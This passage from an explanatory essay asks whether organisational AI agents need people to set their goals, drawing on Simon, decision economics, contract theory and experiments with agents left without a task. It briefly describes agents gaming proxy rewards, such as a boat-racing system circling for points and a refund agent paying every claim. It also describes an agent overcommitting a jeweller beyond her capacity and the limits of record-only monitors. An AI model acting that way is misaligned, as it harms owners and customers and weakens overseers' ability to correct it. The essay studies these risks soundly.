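# Do AI agents in organisations need people to set their goals?

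## Agents, goals and human direction: the terms of the question

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools. It plans, acts, sees the result and acts again without a person scripting each step. Companies use agents to write software, check invoices, forecast demand and monitor stock levels, and some now leave them running for days. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, cites a McKinsey finding that 40% of companies with revenue of a billion dollars or more use agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. If an agent can carry out a job from start to finish, managers must work out what a person still needs to decide.

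At Monks, an agency owned by the advertising group S4 Capital, coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours at a stretch, and larger projects take several days, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. The agents split the work, test their code against the original requirements and review one another's output. Staff write those requirements before the run starts, so they still decide what the software must do, even though they do little while the agents work. Marketing goes less smoothly. When staff ask for bolder ideas, the agents return fifty, of which "maybe only five are OK", says Wesley ter Haar, the agency's chief AI and revenue officer, and experienced people have to pick them out. This whole account of how well the agents perform comes from ter Haar.

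### How an agent works

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software around the language model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model a text containing its instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, say to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model processes the longer text and outputs the next step, perhaps a request for a photograph. This cycle repeats, perhaps with a payment at a later step, until the model outputs that the case is finished.

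*Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes the same cycle. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that a system without this cycle is not an agent, however capable its model. They also warn that a word like "plan" describes outputs that people would associate with planning if a person produced them, and does not imply human-like understanding. The same applies to "decide".

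Someone gives the agent its goal as text, such as "handle refund requests under the policy below", and the harness keeps that text in the model's context. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats the goal as something that conditions a particular run, not as a component of the agent. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton observe that for now people specify most AI systems' end goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. They add that agency does not require this, since people and animals form and change their own end goals. So the definition of an agent does not settle whether agents need people to set their goals.

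Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person's input. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, attributes it to how people configure the system, not to the tools it has. If two shops run the same refund agent with the same payment tool, but one requires approval for every payment above £50, the other shop's agent is more autonomous. Several published schemes grade such differences in levels. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes an older definition from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns itself. A refund agent that has learned to spot fraud from its own cases, but must ask before each payment, has plenty of autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense but very little in the usual one.

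### Direction and oversight

Direction means deciding what an agent is for: its goals, the trade-offs between them and the values that limit them. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a shop's refund desk exists to keep customers who will buy again or to meet the shop's legal duties at the lowest cost, because the same request would get different answers under the two goals. Somebody also has to make trade-offs, which are choices that give up some of one good for more of another. If a customer of six years asks for £40 back three days after the deadline, paying costs £40 but refusing may lose the customer. The facts of the request don't settle the choice, because it depends on how much margin the owner will give up for loyalty. Values rule out some ways of reaching a goal, such as lying to customers to save money.

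Oversight is watching, approving, correcting or stopping what an agent does once it has a goal. At the refund desk, an employee reads a sample of the day's cases, reverses a payment that went to the wrong account, and switches the agent off when it starts paying people twice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in much this way, as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It places the task and its goals in one layer and oversight in another. The separation is useful because an overseer needs a standard to work from. The employee can see that a payment went to the wrong account without knowing what the desk is for, but cannot say whether the late £40 was a mistake until someone has decided the desk's purpose.

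*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also separates who checks, and how often, from who may set or revise the goal. How often to check is an engineering question. Suppose each refund case comes out right with probability at least *p*, given that the cases before it did. Then a run of *L* cases is entirely right with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. If the owner wants to guarantee a probability of at least τ, the longest run between checks is ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 cases, which all come out right with probability at least 0.51. With 14 cases, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.49. The shop can estimate *p* by measuring, but it has to choose τ, because τ sets how much risk to run between checks, and that choice is part of direction.

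The authority to set standards also has legal consequences. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger they could travel first and apply for a reduced fare later, contrary to the airline's rules. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Li and colleagues conclude that an institution is responsible for any standard its system states, and so must specify who may set one.

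In practice, direction and oversight overlap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found software developers revising plans with their agents, and configuring the agents to avoid particular mistakes, before the agents started work. Where nobody can follow an agent in real time, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says people contribute through guardrails set before deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points in a long chain of actions, since people cannot approve every action. As a rough test, holding the agent to an existing standard is oversight, and changing what counts as a good result is direction. A guardrail such as a £50 cap on refunds does both, because it limits the damage from errors and also sets how much the shop will pay for goodwill.

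### A scale of direction

The evidence on agents in organisations comes from very different arrangements, and it helps to sort them by how much of the goal people supplied.

| Direction | What the refund agent receives | What it settles without people |
|---|---|---|
| No task | Tools and time, and no instruction about what to do with them | What to do at all |
| Open-ended goal | "Run the refund desk well" | What "well" means, and every trade-off |
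| Checkable goal | "Match every refund to an order and a payment, with no difference in the totals" | The method |
| Goal with people steering throughout | A goal of either kind, plus a manager who answers questions and changes priorities as cases come in | The steps between one human decision and the next |

An open-ended goal is a broad aim with no fixed test of success, while a checkable goal is one a machine can test. The scale does not measure hours of human work. People may need days to write a checkable goal and no time to supervise the run.

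Results across the scale need careful comparison because the goals differ in kind as well as in the amount of direction. Developers train models with rewards for outputs that a program can verify. Reid and colleagues point out that software suits this kind of training because errors surface quickly, while law needs a qualified practitioner to judge the result and long-range planning has no ground truth to check against. An agent may therefore do well with a checkable goal because of its training rather than better direction.

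Benchmarks also tend to use well-defined tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built its best-known benchmark from tasks that a computer can score, and conceded that this tends to reduce "task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". Witkin uses this passage against METR in *Against the METR graph*. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. METR has since added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

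Some goals only look checkable. The refund agent can meet the target "Close 95% of cases within the hour" by paying everyone. The share of cases closed is easy to count, but it is a proxy measure, a number that stands in for what people want and that an agent can raise without delivering it.

### Unproductive activity, failure and harm

Unproductive activity is work that uses time or money and yields nothing the organisation or its customers would use or pay for, regardless of how much effort it took or how polished the result is. For example, on a day without requests, the refund agent might write a report on the lack of refunds, reformat the policy document and send the manager a summary of both. If nobody has any use for them, the day was unproductive.

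An agent fails when it tries to do something wanted and does not succeed, as when the payment system rejects the refund and the customer goes on waiting. Failure can be hard to spot because, as Clark notes, agents tend to go wrong silently where other software crashes or shows an error. Harm, in the sense that matters for goal-setting, is succeeding at the wrong thing. A refund agent told to raise satisfaction scores, for example, might pay every claim, honest or not, which raises the scores but loses the shop money. TechRadar's *The more autonomous AI becomes, the more human strategy matters*, an opinion piece by a company president, describes a marketing version in which every step works as designed but the result is bad because nobody thought the objective through. A better model or better tools may fix a failure, but a more capable model would not prevent this kind of harm, which requires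 a better goal.

Low yield does not make the fifty bold ideas at Monks unproductive under the strict definition, since staff use five of them. Ter Haar's complaint is that finding the five can take longer than they are worth, so the search time has to be weighed against the benefit. Hours of activity are not much evidence of productivity either way. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output, but this missing evidence does not prove that the agents wasted the extra hours.

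### Three claims that people run together

The case for human direction usually mixes three claims:

1. Agents without a goal do nothing useful.
2. Agents with a goal still need people for trade-offs and values.
3. People should decide even where agents would decide well.

An experiment can test the claim that agents without a goal do nothing useful by giving agents tools and time but no task, then finding out whether anyone wants what they make. Transcripts of strange behaviour do not settle the matter, because how strange or tidy output looks does not determine whether it is useful. A single useful product would disprove the literal claim, so it is better to test how often agents make something useful and at what cost. A shop run badly by an AI agent is not evidence for the claim, because that agent has a goal.

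Agents with a goal may still need people for trade-offs and values, for two different reasons. Agents may be poor at weighing one good against another, in which case the need shrinks as models improve. Or only the owner may know how much each good matters, in which case even an excellent model has to ask or guess. Li and colleagues prove something close to this second point. If two runs leave identical records but differ on whether the agent kept to its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly, and adding more monitors of the same record does not help. For example, a bibliography entry can look the same whether or not the cited paper exists, and only a search of the literature can settle it. Similarly, the refund agent's record does not include the owner's view of the late £40 until someone writes it down.

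A more informative test than counting human interventions would give the same agent the same goal, with and without people making the trade-offs, and let the owner and customers judge the results. eWeek reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one intervention, but such counts treat restarting a crashed script the same as changing the aim. The figures also go out of date quickly. For research tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents' success rate without help was 23% in March and 46% in October.

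The claim that people should decide even where agents would decide well is about authority, so no measurement of agents' skill can refute it. Li and colleagues call who may revise a goal a normative question, and they answer that human judgement cannot be eliminated. That answer covers AI systems that serve human purposes, so much of it follows from the choice of systems.

Evidence can still show how much performance is lost by insisting that people decide. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. Someone who wants people to decide regardless can consider that loss worth bearing, but its size still needs to be measured for each decision. Evidence can also show whether the person really decides. For example, a manager who signs off four hundred refunds an hour has formal authority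 over them but no time to consider each one.

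## Arguments for and against human goal-setting

### Facts do not supply an aim

The oldest argument for human direction comes from *Administrative Behavior*, political scientist Herbert Simon's study of how organisations make decisions, first published in 1947. Simon (1997) calls a judgement a value judgement so far as it selects a final goal, and a factual judgement so far as it concerns how to achieve that goal. A town planning a new street needs facts, such as how long each type of pavement lasts and what each route would cost. It must also decide how much delay is worth one fewer accident, which those facts cannot settle.

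Applied to an AI agent, the argument has four steps:

1. To choose an action, an agent needs a value premise, which is a statement of what to aim for, as well as facts about the situation.
2. No quantity of facts yields a value premise.
3. Observing, calculating and learning give an agent only more facts.
4. So its value premises have to come from people.

Simon took the second step from philosophy. According to *Empiricism in Herbert Simon*, he studied under the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap and held that value elements cannot be "objectively described as correct or incorrect". The argument about agents needs only the weaker claim that no objective moral truth settles whether a particular shop should stay small or open ten branches, which even someone who believes in such truths can accept. In a later book, quoted in Smus's reading notes, Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental", meaning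 that it can help people reach a goal but cannot choose the goal.

An instruction such as "run the refund desk efficiently" therefore doesn't specify a goal. For Simon, being efficient means reaching a goal using the fewest resources, and the criterion is "completely neutral" about which goal. An agent could be efficient at keeping customers or at turning them away.

The weak step is the claim that an agent has only facts to work with. Developers train language models on human writing and then train them further to give answers that people approve of, so a model with no instructions about manners will still usually answer a rude customer politely. Simon's own account allows for this, since he lists training among the ways an organisation influences its staff and notes that it can instil the values they decide by, which lets supervisors check less. A trained model can similarly act on aims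 that its manager never gave it. Those aims came from people, though not necessarily from the shop's owners.

The useful question is then whose aims the agent acts on. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares companies, whose goals are set by management, with systems of agents, whose goals are set by either the user or the provider. If the shop owner gives the agent no goal, it acts on the provider's choices. That may do no harm where nearly everyone agrees, such as on not lying to customers, but the provider cannot have trained the agent on the owner's plan to close the shop next spring.

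Simon gives an example of someone applying good values in the wrong role. He imagines a fire chief who decides that parks matter more than fire engines and turns the fire department into a recreation department. The town might need parks more, but it set up a fire department and nobody asked the chief to reconsider that choice.

It is hard to have people settle values and agents settle facts because, as Simon concedes, the problems that reach an administrator mix the two. A police force treats catching criminals partly as an end in itself and partly as a means of protecting citizens. A refund agent told to catch dishonest claims faces the same ambiguity. If the only purpose is to save money, the agent should stop checking once the checks cost more than they save, but it should continue for longer if the owner also thinks cheats should not get away with it.

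### Forecasts and payoffs

Economists have built a related distinction into a model of what AI does to the demand for human skill. Decision theory, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, explain it, assigns probabilities to outcomes, which is prediction, and values to their consequences, which is judgement. Their earlier and more formal treatment is *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). A decision-maker there chooses an action *x* without being sure of the state of the world, θ. A prediction *s* gives each state a probability, and the best action is the one with the largest value of

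Σ *P*(θ | *s*) × *u*(*x*, θ),

where *u* is the payoff from taking action *x* in state θ and the sum runs over the possible states. Textbook decision theory takes *u* as known. Agrawal and his co-authors ask how anyone comes to know it, and they assume that a person has to work it out, at some cost in time and effort, for each combination of action and state. A bank deciding whether to approve a card payment needs the probability of fraud. Unless it is certain either way, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through.

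Suppose a refund desk can pay a customer $30 to remove a 30% chance of losing them. A firm that values the customer at $200 should pay, because it avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × $200 = $60. A firm that values the customer at $50 should not, because it avoids an expected loss of only $15. Both firms could have bought the same forecast from the same supplier, but the right decision differs because they value the customer differently.

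In general, a firm should pay a refund when the probability of losing the customer times the customer's value exceeds the cost of the refund. At a 30% risk and a cost of $30, it should pay if the customer is worth more than $100. The first firm should pay whenever the risk is above 15%, and the second only when it is above 60%. An agent therefore needs to know the owner's valuation only when the risk is between 15% and 60%, because both firms should refuse below that range and pay above it. *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025) reports the view, from an interview with Agrawal, that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. Even if that is true, it matters less in practice because many decisions require no such weighing.

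The $200 is also partly a forecast. A customer's value to a shop is mostly the profit on their future purchases, which an agent with the sales records can estimate. The owner still has to decide how to weigh profit in three years against cash this month, and whether to treat a long-standing customer generously when that is unprofitable. These decisions are a smaller part of the judgement, but they can still determine the outcome. Judgement in the economists' sense therefore covers more than Simon's value premises, and better forecasting can replace some of it.

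Agents may be able to infer the rest from what people have already decided. Simon describes a recreation administrator who never weighs children's health against the prevention of delinquency, but whose programme emphasises athletics for adolescent boys. In practice, those decisions give each aim a weight. The same reasoning applies to refunds. If a manager paid $30 refunds when the risk of losing the customer was 20% and refused them when it was 10%, the manager was acting as though a customer is worth between $150 and $300. More decisions would narrow the range.

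Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb ruled out this possibility by assumption in 2019, because they thought AI could not work out a person's payoffs except through simple experiments in closed settings. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) challenges that assumption. It argues that the need for human judgement shrinks as agents learn, whereas the earlier work treated it as a fixed gap between rigid machines and flexible people. The three economists have since distinguished between two abilities, arguing in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) that the ability to spot an opportunity to improve a process always becomes more valuable as AI tools improve, while the ability to pick the right action in a given state may not. At the refund desk, an agent might learn which claims to pay, but someone would still have to notice that half of them come from one badly packed model of kettle. *Some Simple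 Economics of AGI* predicts that agents will acquire both abilities.

Inferring what managers value from their past decisions fails in some predictable ways. A $30 refund shows only that the manager's estimate of the risk of losing the customer, multiplied by the customer's value, came to more than $30. A manager who put the risk at 60% and the value at $60 would pay, and so would one who put the risk at 20% and the value at $180, because both products are $36. If an agent has a better forecast of 30%, the expected loss is $18 with the first manager's value, so it should refuse, but $54 with the second's, so it should pay. Unless somebody recorded the managers' risk estimates, the agent cannot tell from the refunds alone which manager to follow.

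Past decisions may also reflect priorities that nobody chose. Simon says that the recreation administrator's emphasis on athletics may never have been a conscious preference, so an agent that copied it could make policy of something nobody intended. Past decisions are also a poor guide when the owner's aims change. A shop that used to spend money on keeping customers loyal has little reason to do so in the month before it closes. Sometimes the owner has not yet formed a preference for the agent to infer. Simonsen's lecture notes, *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), quote Simon's point that people can only imperfectly anticipate how they will value consequences they have not experienced. An owner who has never refused a bereaved customer may not know what matters to them until the case comes up.

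### What a written goal leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an owner cannot fully remove this guesswork by writing the values down. They compare an AI agent's goal to a contract. A complete contract would specify what happens for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long held that people can rarely write one, because nobody can imagine every circumstance, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

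The argument for keeping people involved goes like this:

1. Any goal that people write for an agent omits something they care about.
2. An agent that pursues the written goal will sacrifice what it omits whenever that raises the agent's score.
3. The better the agent is at raising its score, the more such openings it finds.
4. So people who know what the goal omits need to be able to change it.

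Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best-known example is a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It circled a group of targets collecting points and never finished the race. They consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than a sign of careless design. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) expresses the problem as *D* = *U* − *W*, where *U* is the objective of the AI system doing the work and *W* is the welfare of the person it works for. If the refund agent's objective counts only closed cases, every false claim it pays raises *U* and lowers *W*. When one agent passes work to another, *W* is still the welfare of the person at the start of the chain.

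In *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, Voloshin (2026) invents a small jewellery maker who asks an agent to "increase visibility". The agent does so by committing her to supply large retailers with more pieces than she can make, which puts her business in trouble. Voloshin, who runs a firm that sells AI integration, recommends measurable goals and narrow permissions.

Narrow permissions would have saved the jeweller, since an agent that cannot sign contracts cannot overcommit her. Measurable goals are a less certain remedy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on research into employment contracts which found that rewarding the easily measured part of a job can damage the rest. Paying mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary, because bonuses for test results would draw effort away from teaching creative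 problem-solving. By the same reasoning, an owner who cannot measure how carefully the refund agent checks for fraud might get better work by not rewarding speed, even though speed is easy to measure.

The argument also counts against having a person write one instruction and then leave, because its first premise covers every written goal, whoever wrote it. It supports having people come back to revise their instructions. Contract theorists call this planned renegotiation, in which the parties deliberately leave terms open because they expect to know more later. Some managers prefer to give agents a purpose instead of a goal, which leaves more to interpretation from the start.

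Contract economics does not always support giving the employer control, either. When a contract cannot cover everything, somebody needs the authority to decide the remaining cases, and joint profit is highest when that authority goes to the party whose decisions in those cases affect profit most. If that party is the worker, the best arrangement may be to sell the worker the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, which is to reward a system for the performance of the whole business as well as for its own narrow task. A program that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the size of the network and penalised for bad press, because an offensive tag would shrink the network and attract bad press.

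Human workers often fill gaps in their instructions. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that appears in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or at least embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to draw on norms outside the written goal, but they doubt that designers could simply install a community's values. The vase may not matter if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but it may matter a great deal if the patients regard it as sacred.

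Their 2018 paper concerns agents that receive their goals as numerical rewards. A refund agent built on a language model receives its goal in words, and its training text is full of the customs that make a person walk round a vase. This weakens the second premise, since such an agent can consider more than the wording of its goal. Experiments are needed to show by how much. If agents turn out to be good at supplying unwritten terms, an owner can safely give shorter instructions and revisit them less often.

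### Who may choose, and who answers for it

Some people would object to leaving goals to an agent even if it inferred the owner's values perfectly and filled every gap as the owner would have, because they care who has the right to choose. In Simon's example of a fire chief, a town can hold the chief to account because someone else set the department's objective. A chief who could choose any objective could never be said to have missed it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw another reason from welfare economics. When people's interests conflict, their individual preferences do not add up to a single coherent ranking. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and being better at forecasting does not give anyone the right to make that judgement, which will go against some of the people it affects.

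The best-known case against leaving agents to themselves rests more on risk than on who has the standing to set goals. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, sorts agents into five levels, from models whose output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next to models that write and run new code. It then examines how moving up the levels affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow, while for efficiency and the relevance of results, both benefits and risks grow. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and favours semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

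Their most vivid evidence is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews ran to their stations. People compared the warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The episode is good evidence for an independent check before an irreversible act, but weaker evidence that the check has to be human, because comparing the systems exposed the error. Even so, few people would want software to make the final decision about a nuclear launch.

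Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned expectation, because they reviewed products, industry surveys and earlier research but did not measure how much harm agents caused at each level. Their scale records who controls the program, which is different from who sets its goals. In their example of the top level, the model writes code in response to a user's request, so the user still supplies the goal. The coding agents at Monks would also sit near the top of the scale, although staff write their requirements. Mitchell and colleagues' case is therefore mostly for oversight, especially for people being able to say no. They acknowledge the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could offset human error and irrationality or help solve problems such as hunger, but reply that people should keep some control even over much more capable systems.

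A simpler objection to the accountability argument is that a person can be answerable for an agent without choosing its goals. An owner who lets an agent decide everything still has to answer for the results, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. But liability protects customers mainly by making owners careful beforehand, and an owner who neither chose nor understood the agent's goals has few ways to be careful other than switching it off.

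### The case for less direction

The most common complaint about human involvement is that people are slow, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* takes human time as its fundamental constraint. Suppose a refund agent needs two minutes per case, so it can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, while a manager needs five minutes per decision and can make 96. If the manager has to approve every case, only 96 are completed and the agent is idle for 60% of the day. If only one case in five needs approval, those 48 decisions take the manager four hours and all 240 cases are completed.

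The manager, by contrast, can write down a number for what a customer is worth in a few minutes, and that number then applies to thousands of cases. So speed is a strong argument against having people approve each step, but a weak one against having them decide what the desk is for. The second argument becomes somewhat stronger when conditions change so often that the owner has to keep revising the number.

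People are also inconsistent. Mitchell and colleagues concede that mood, hunger, lack of sleep and prejudice affect how people treat customers, and that software might be fairer in this respect. They add that language models are also highly inconsistent, and that identical treatment can be unfair to people who need more help. An owner can reduce both kinds of inconsistency by stating a rule, which is itself a form of human direction. If an employee pays a claim on Monday and refuses an identical one on Friday, that is a good reason to stop letting the employee decide individual claims, but it doesn't show the agent which decision was right.

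Close supervision can make a subordinate's work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model that separates a boss's right to overrule a subordinate from having enough information to use that right. If the boss has both, a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate a problem thoroughly. The boss may get better work by staying uninformed, because that makes a promise not to interfere credible. The model is about people with motives of their own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider its extension to AI speculative, since it matters only for a system that adjusts its behaviour to the chance of being overruled.

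A deeper objection to human goal-setting is that organisations seldom have a settled goal to give agents. The 2019 essay *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* criticises Simon for describing organisations as too rational and their hierarchy of purposes as too tidy. It argues that departments act sensibly from their own point of view, on incomplete information, and that the organisation as a whole is rarely coherent. Goals often emerge from what an organisation has already done, as they did for the recreation administrator. If people find their goals by acting, agents could do the same, and requiring someone to state the goal in advance would hold agents to a standard that few companies meet.

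The objection is right about how organisations work, but goals that emerge in this way depend on people reacting. In Simon's example of a shoe factory, the owner wants profit, the employees want wages and the customers want shoes. Making shoes becomes the factory's objective because it serves all three. The owner and the customers still have their reasons for wanting shoes if agents replace the employees. If an agent also replaces the owner, the customers remain, and their purchases will still steer the business. Simonsen also quotes Simon as saying that organisations constantly adapt their objectives to customers' changing values.

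One argument for human goal-setting is that sales figures can be used to rule out goals that lose money, but not to decide which profitable goals are worth pursuing. A shop can survive by selling good kettles at a fair price or by talking people into warranties they will never use, and an agent that learned only from sales might settle on either. Someone, perhaps the owner or a regulator, has to decide which kind of shop is worth running.

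Andon Labs, a start-up that runs businesses with AI agents, rejects human safeguards more strongly. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the investor's profile of the start-up, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and says the company aims for autonomous organisations without them. The profile gives no argument for this, but one possible argument is that people cannot follow agents that work quickly and in large numbers, so their approval becomes a formality, and a company that trusts it neglects safeguards that would work. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though it could be right even so. But the conclusion concerns oversight rather than goal-setting, because the company still decides which businesses to launch and why.

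### What the arguments predict

| Argument | What the evidence should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supply no aim | Agents without a task fall back on aims from training, so models from different developers do different things in the same surroundings | Agents with nothing but a shop's records regularly choose what its owner would have chosen |
| Payoffs need human judgement | Agents do better when people state their values, especially where owners are unusual and forecasts uncertain | Agents that infer values from past decisions satisfy owners equally well |
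| Written goals leave gaps | Damage falls on things the goal omits and grows as agents improve at the stated goal, and later corrections help more than longer instructions | Stronger models respect unwritten limits more reliably than weaker ones |
| Risk rises with autonomy | The same agent on the same job causes more harm as it gets more freedom | Harm stays level, or falls because people were causing some of it |
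| People are the bottleneck | Removing approvals raises output that owners and customers would pay for | Output rises but its value does not |

The claim that people have a right to set the goals is missing from the table because it makes no prediction about performance.

Success at a checkable goal is weak evidence against the argument from judgement. An agent that matches every refund to a payment shows skill at the method, but somebody has already decided that matching is what counts. In a better test, researchers could give an agent the $30 cost and the 30% forecast without saying what the customer is worth, and record whether it asks, guesses or looks through past cases. The owner could then say whether the decision was right.

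## Experiments with agents given no task

If facts alone don't give an agent an aim, agents without a task should differ depending on who trained them. Several researchers have tested this by giving agents tools and time but no task. They still had to give some instruction, because a language model outputs nothing without a prompt, so they told the agent that it could choose for itself what to do.

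### What agents take up

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." In each cycle the agent could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered. What the agent wrote at the end of each cycle became the input to the next.

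Agents built projects in seven of the 18 runs, studied themselves in four and turned to philosophy in seven. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. xAI's Grok 4 was the only model to do all three, once each.

The projects were orderly. In one, o3 studied how ants find short routes by following scent left by other ants, and devised a similar algorithm that could also mark routes to avoid. It worked out when the algorithm would converge and wrote a simulation in Python. It couldn't run the code, so it traced through the program step by step and found four bugs. In a self-study, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and decided to predict only the type of action in future. One Opus run began with the question of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the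 same ship. After the operator mentioned being mortal, it ended with reflections on how being finite creates meaning.

The split between developers fits the prediction, although three runs per model is a small sample. The operator's remarks steered some runs, and the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so an agent that did nothing would have disobeyed it. Szeider classified what the agents did but did not assess whether anyone could use the results, so the value of the ant algorithm remains unknown.

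A software engineer's account is consistent with this, but it is a single anecdote. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent proposed features, a second wrote them, a third tested them and a fourth documented them. Over a week the agents kept delivering code, but the changes shrank to renaming variables and fixing errors that could never occur. Ou then removed the documenter and the tester. After some 500 rounds the program had grown to sixty or seventy thousand lines, and when the agents tried to tidy it up, it stopped working.

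Finally, Ou left one agent alone with a clean computer and told it to decide what to do. Each time Ou restarted the experiment, Anthropic's Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. After 42 rounds, both programs were too tangled to maintain. The lack of a goal may not be the cause, since the larger pipeline also broke down once it had no tester or documenter. Ou also notes that a computer with a terminal encourages programming, and that the experiments did not compare model versions.

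### How widely agents choose

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared the range of goals that 175 people and five models chose in a game about brewing potions. Each model played a text version 50 times. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions as the goal, then picks two or four ingredients in an order that the player has to discover, and the game shows whether the recipe worked. Players have 144 turns of free choice and earn nothing extra for learning more recipes. They then take a surprise test on all the recipes.

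They measured the breadth of choice by its entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of turns a player spends on each potion. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and a player who divides the turns equally among all six scores ln 6, or about 1.79.

| Player | Entropy of goals | Correct during free choice | Correct in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
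| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur (a model trained on psychology experiments) | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |

A player who chose one potion on 140 turns and another on the remaining four would have an entropy of 0.13, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly explored. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and repeated it. Its median test score was 17%, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. In every run, Claude most often chose the first potion on the list, and it kept doing so even though it nearly always got the recipe wrong. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to reason step by step, its entropy fell further, to 0.04. Gemini, however, explored almost as widely as people and learned more than they did.

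Whether GPT-5 chose badly depends on what someone wants from it. Its choices would suit someone who wanted a steady supply of one potion, but not someone who wanted an apprentice. Molinaro and colleagues say that matching human choices is not always desirable.

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, offered a much wider choice. Its users bred pictures, each produced by a small neural network that took the position of a point and output its colour. The site showed a set of pictures, the user picked one or more that looked interesting, and the program made a new set by randomly altering the networks behind them, or by crossing them if the user had picked several. After some rounds, the user published a picture that others could start from. Nobody set a target, yet faces, animals and vehicles emerged, and the archive grew to 9,758 pictures.

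Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners replaced the users with agents, mostly running Gemini 2.5 Pro. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports six runs of 2,000 sessions for each version of the experiment. An agent chose a starting picture, bred 15 pictures at a time for 20 rounds and published one. The researchers had to impose the 20 rounds because agents that were free to decide published quickly and stopped.

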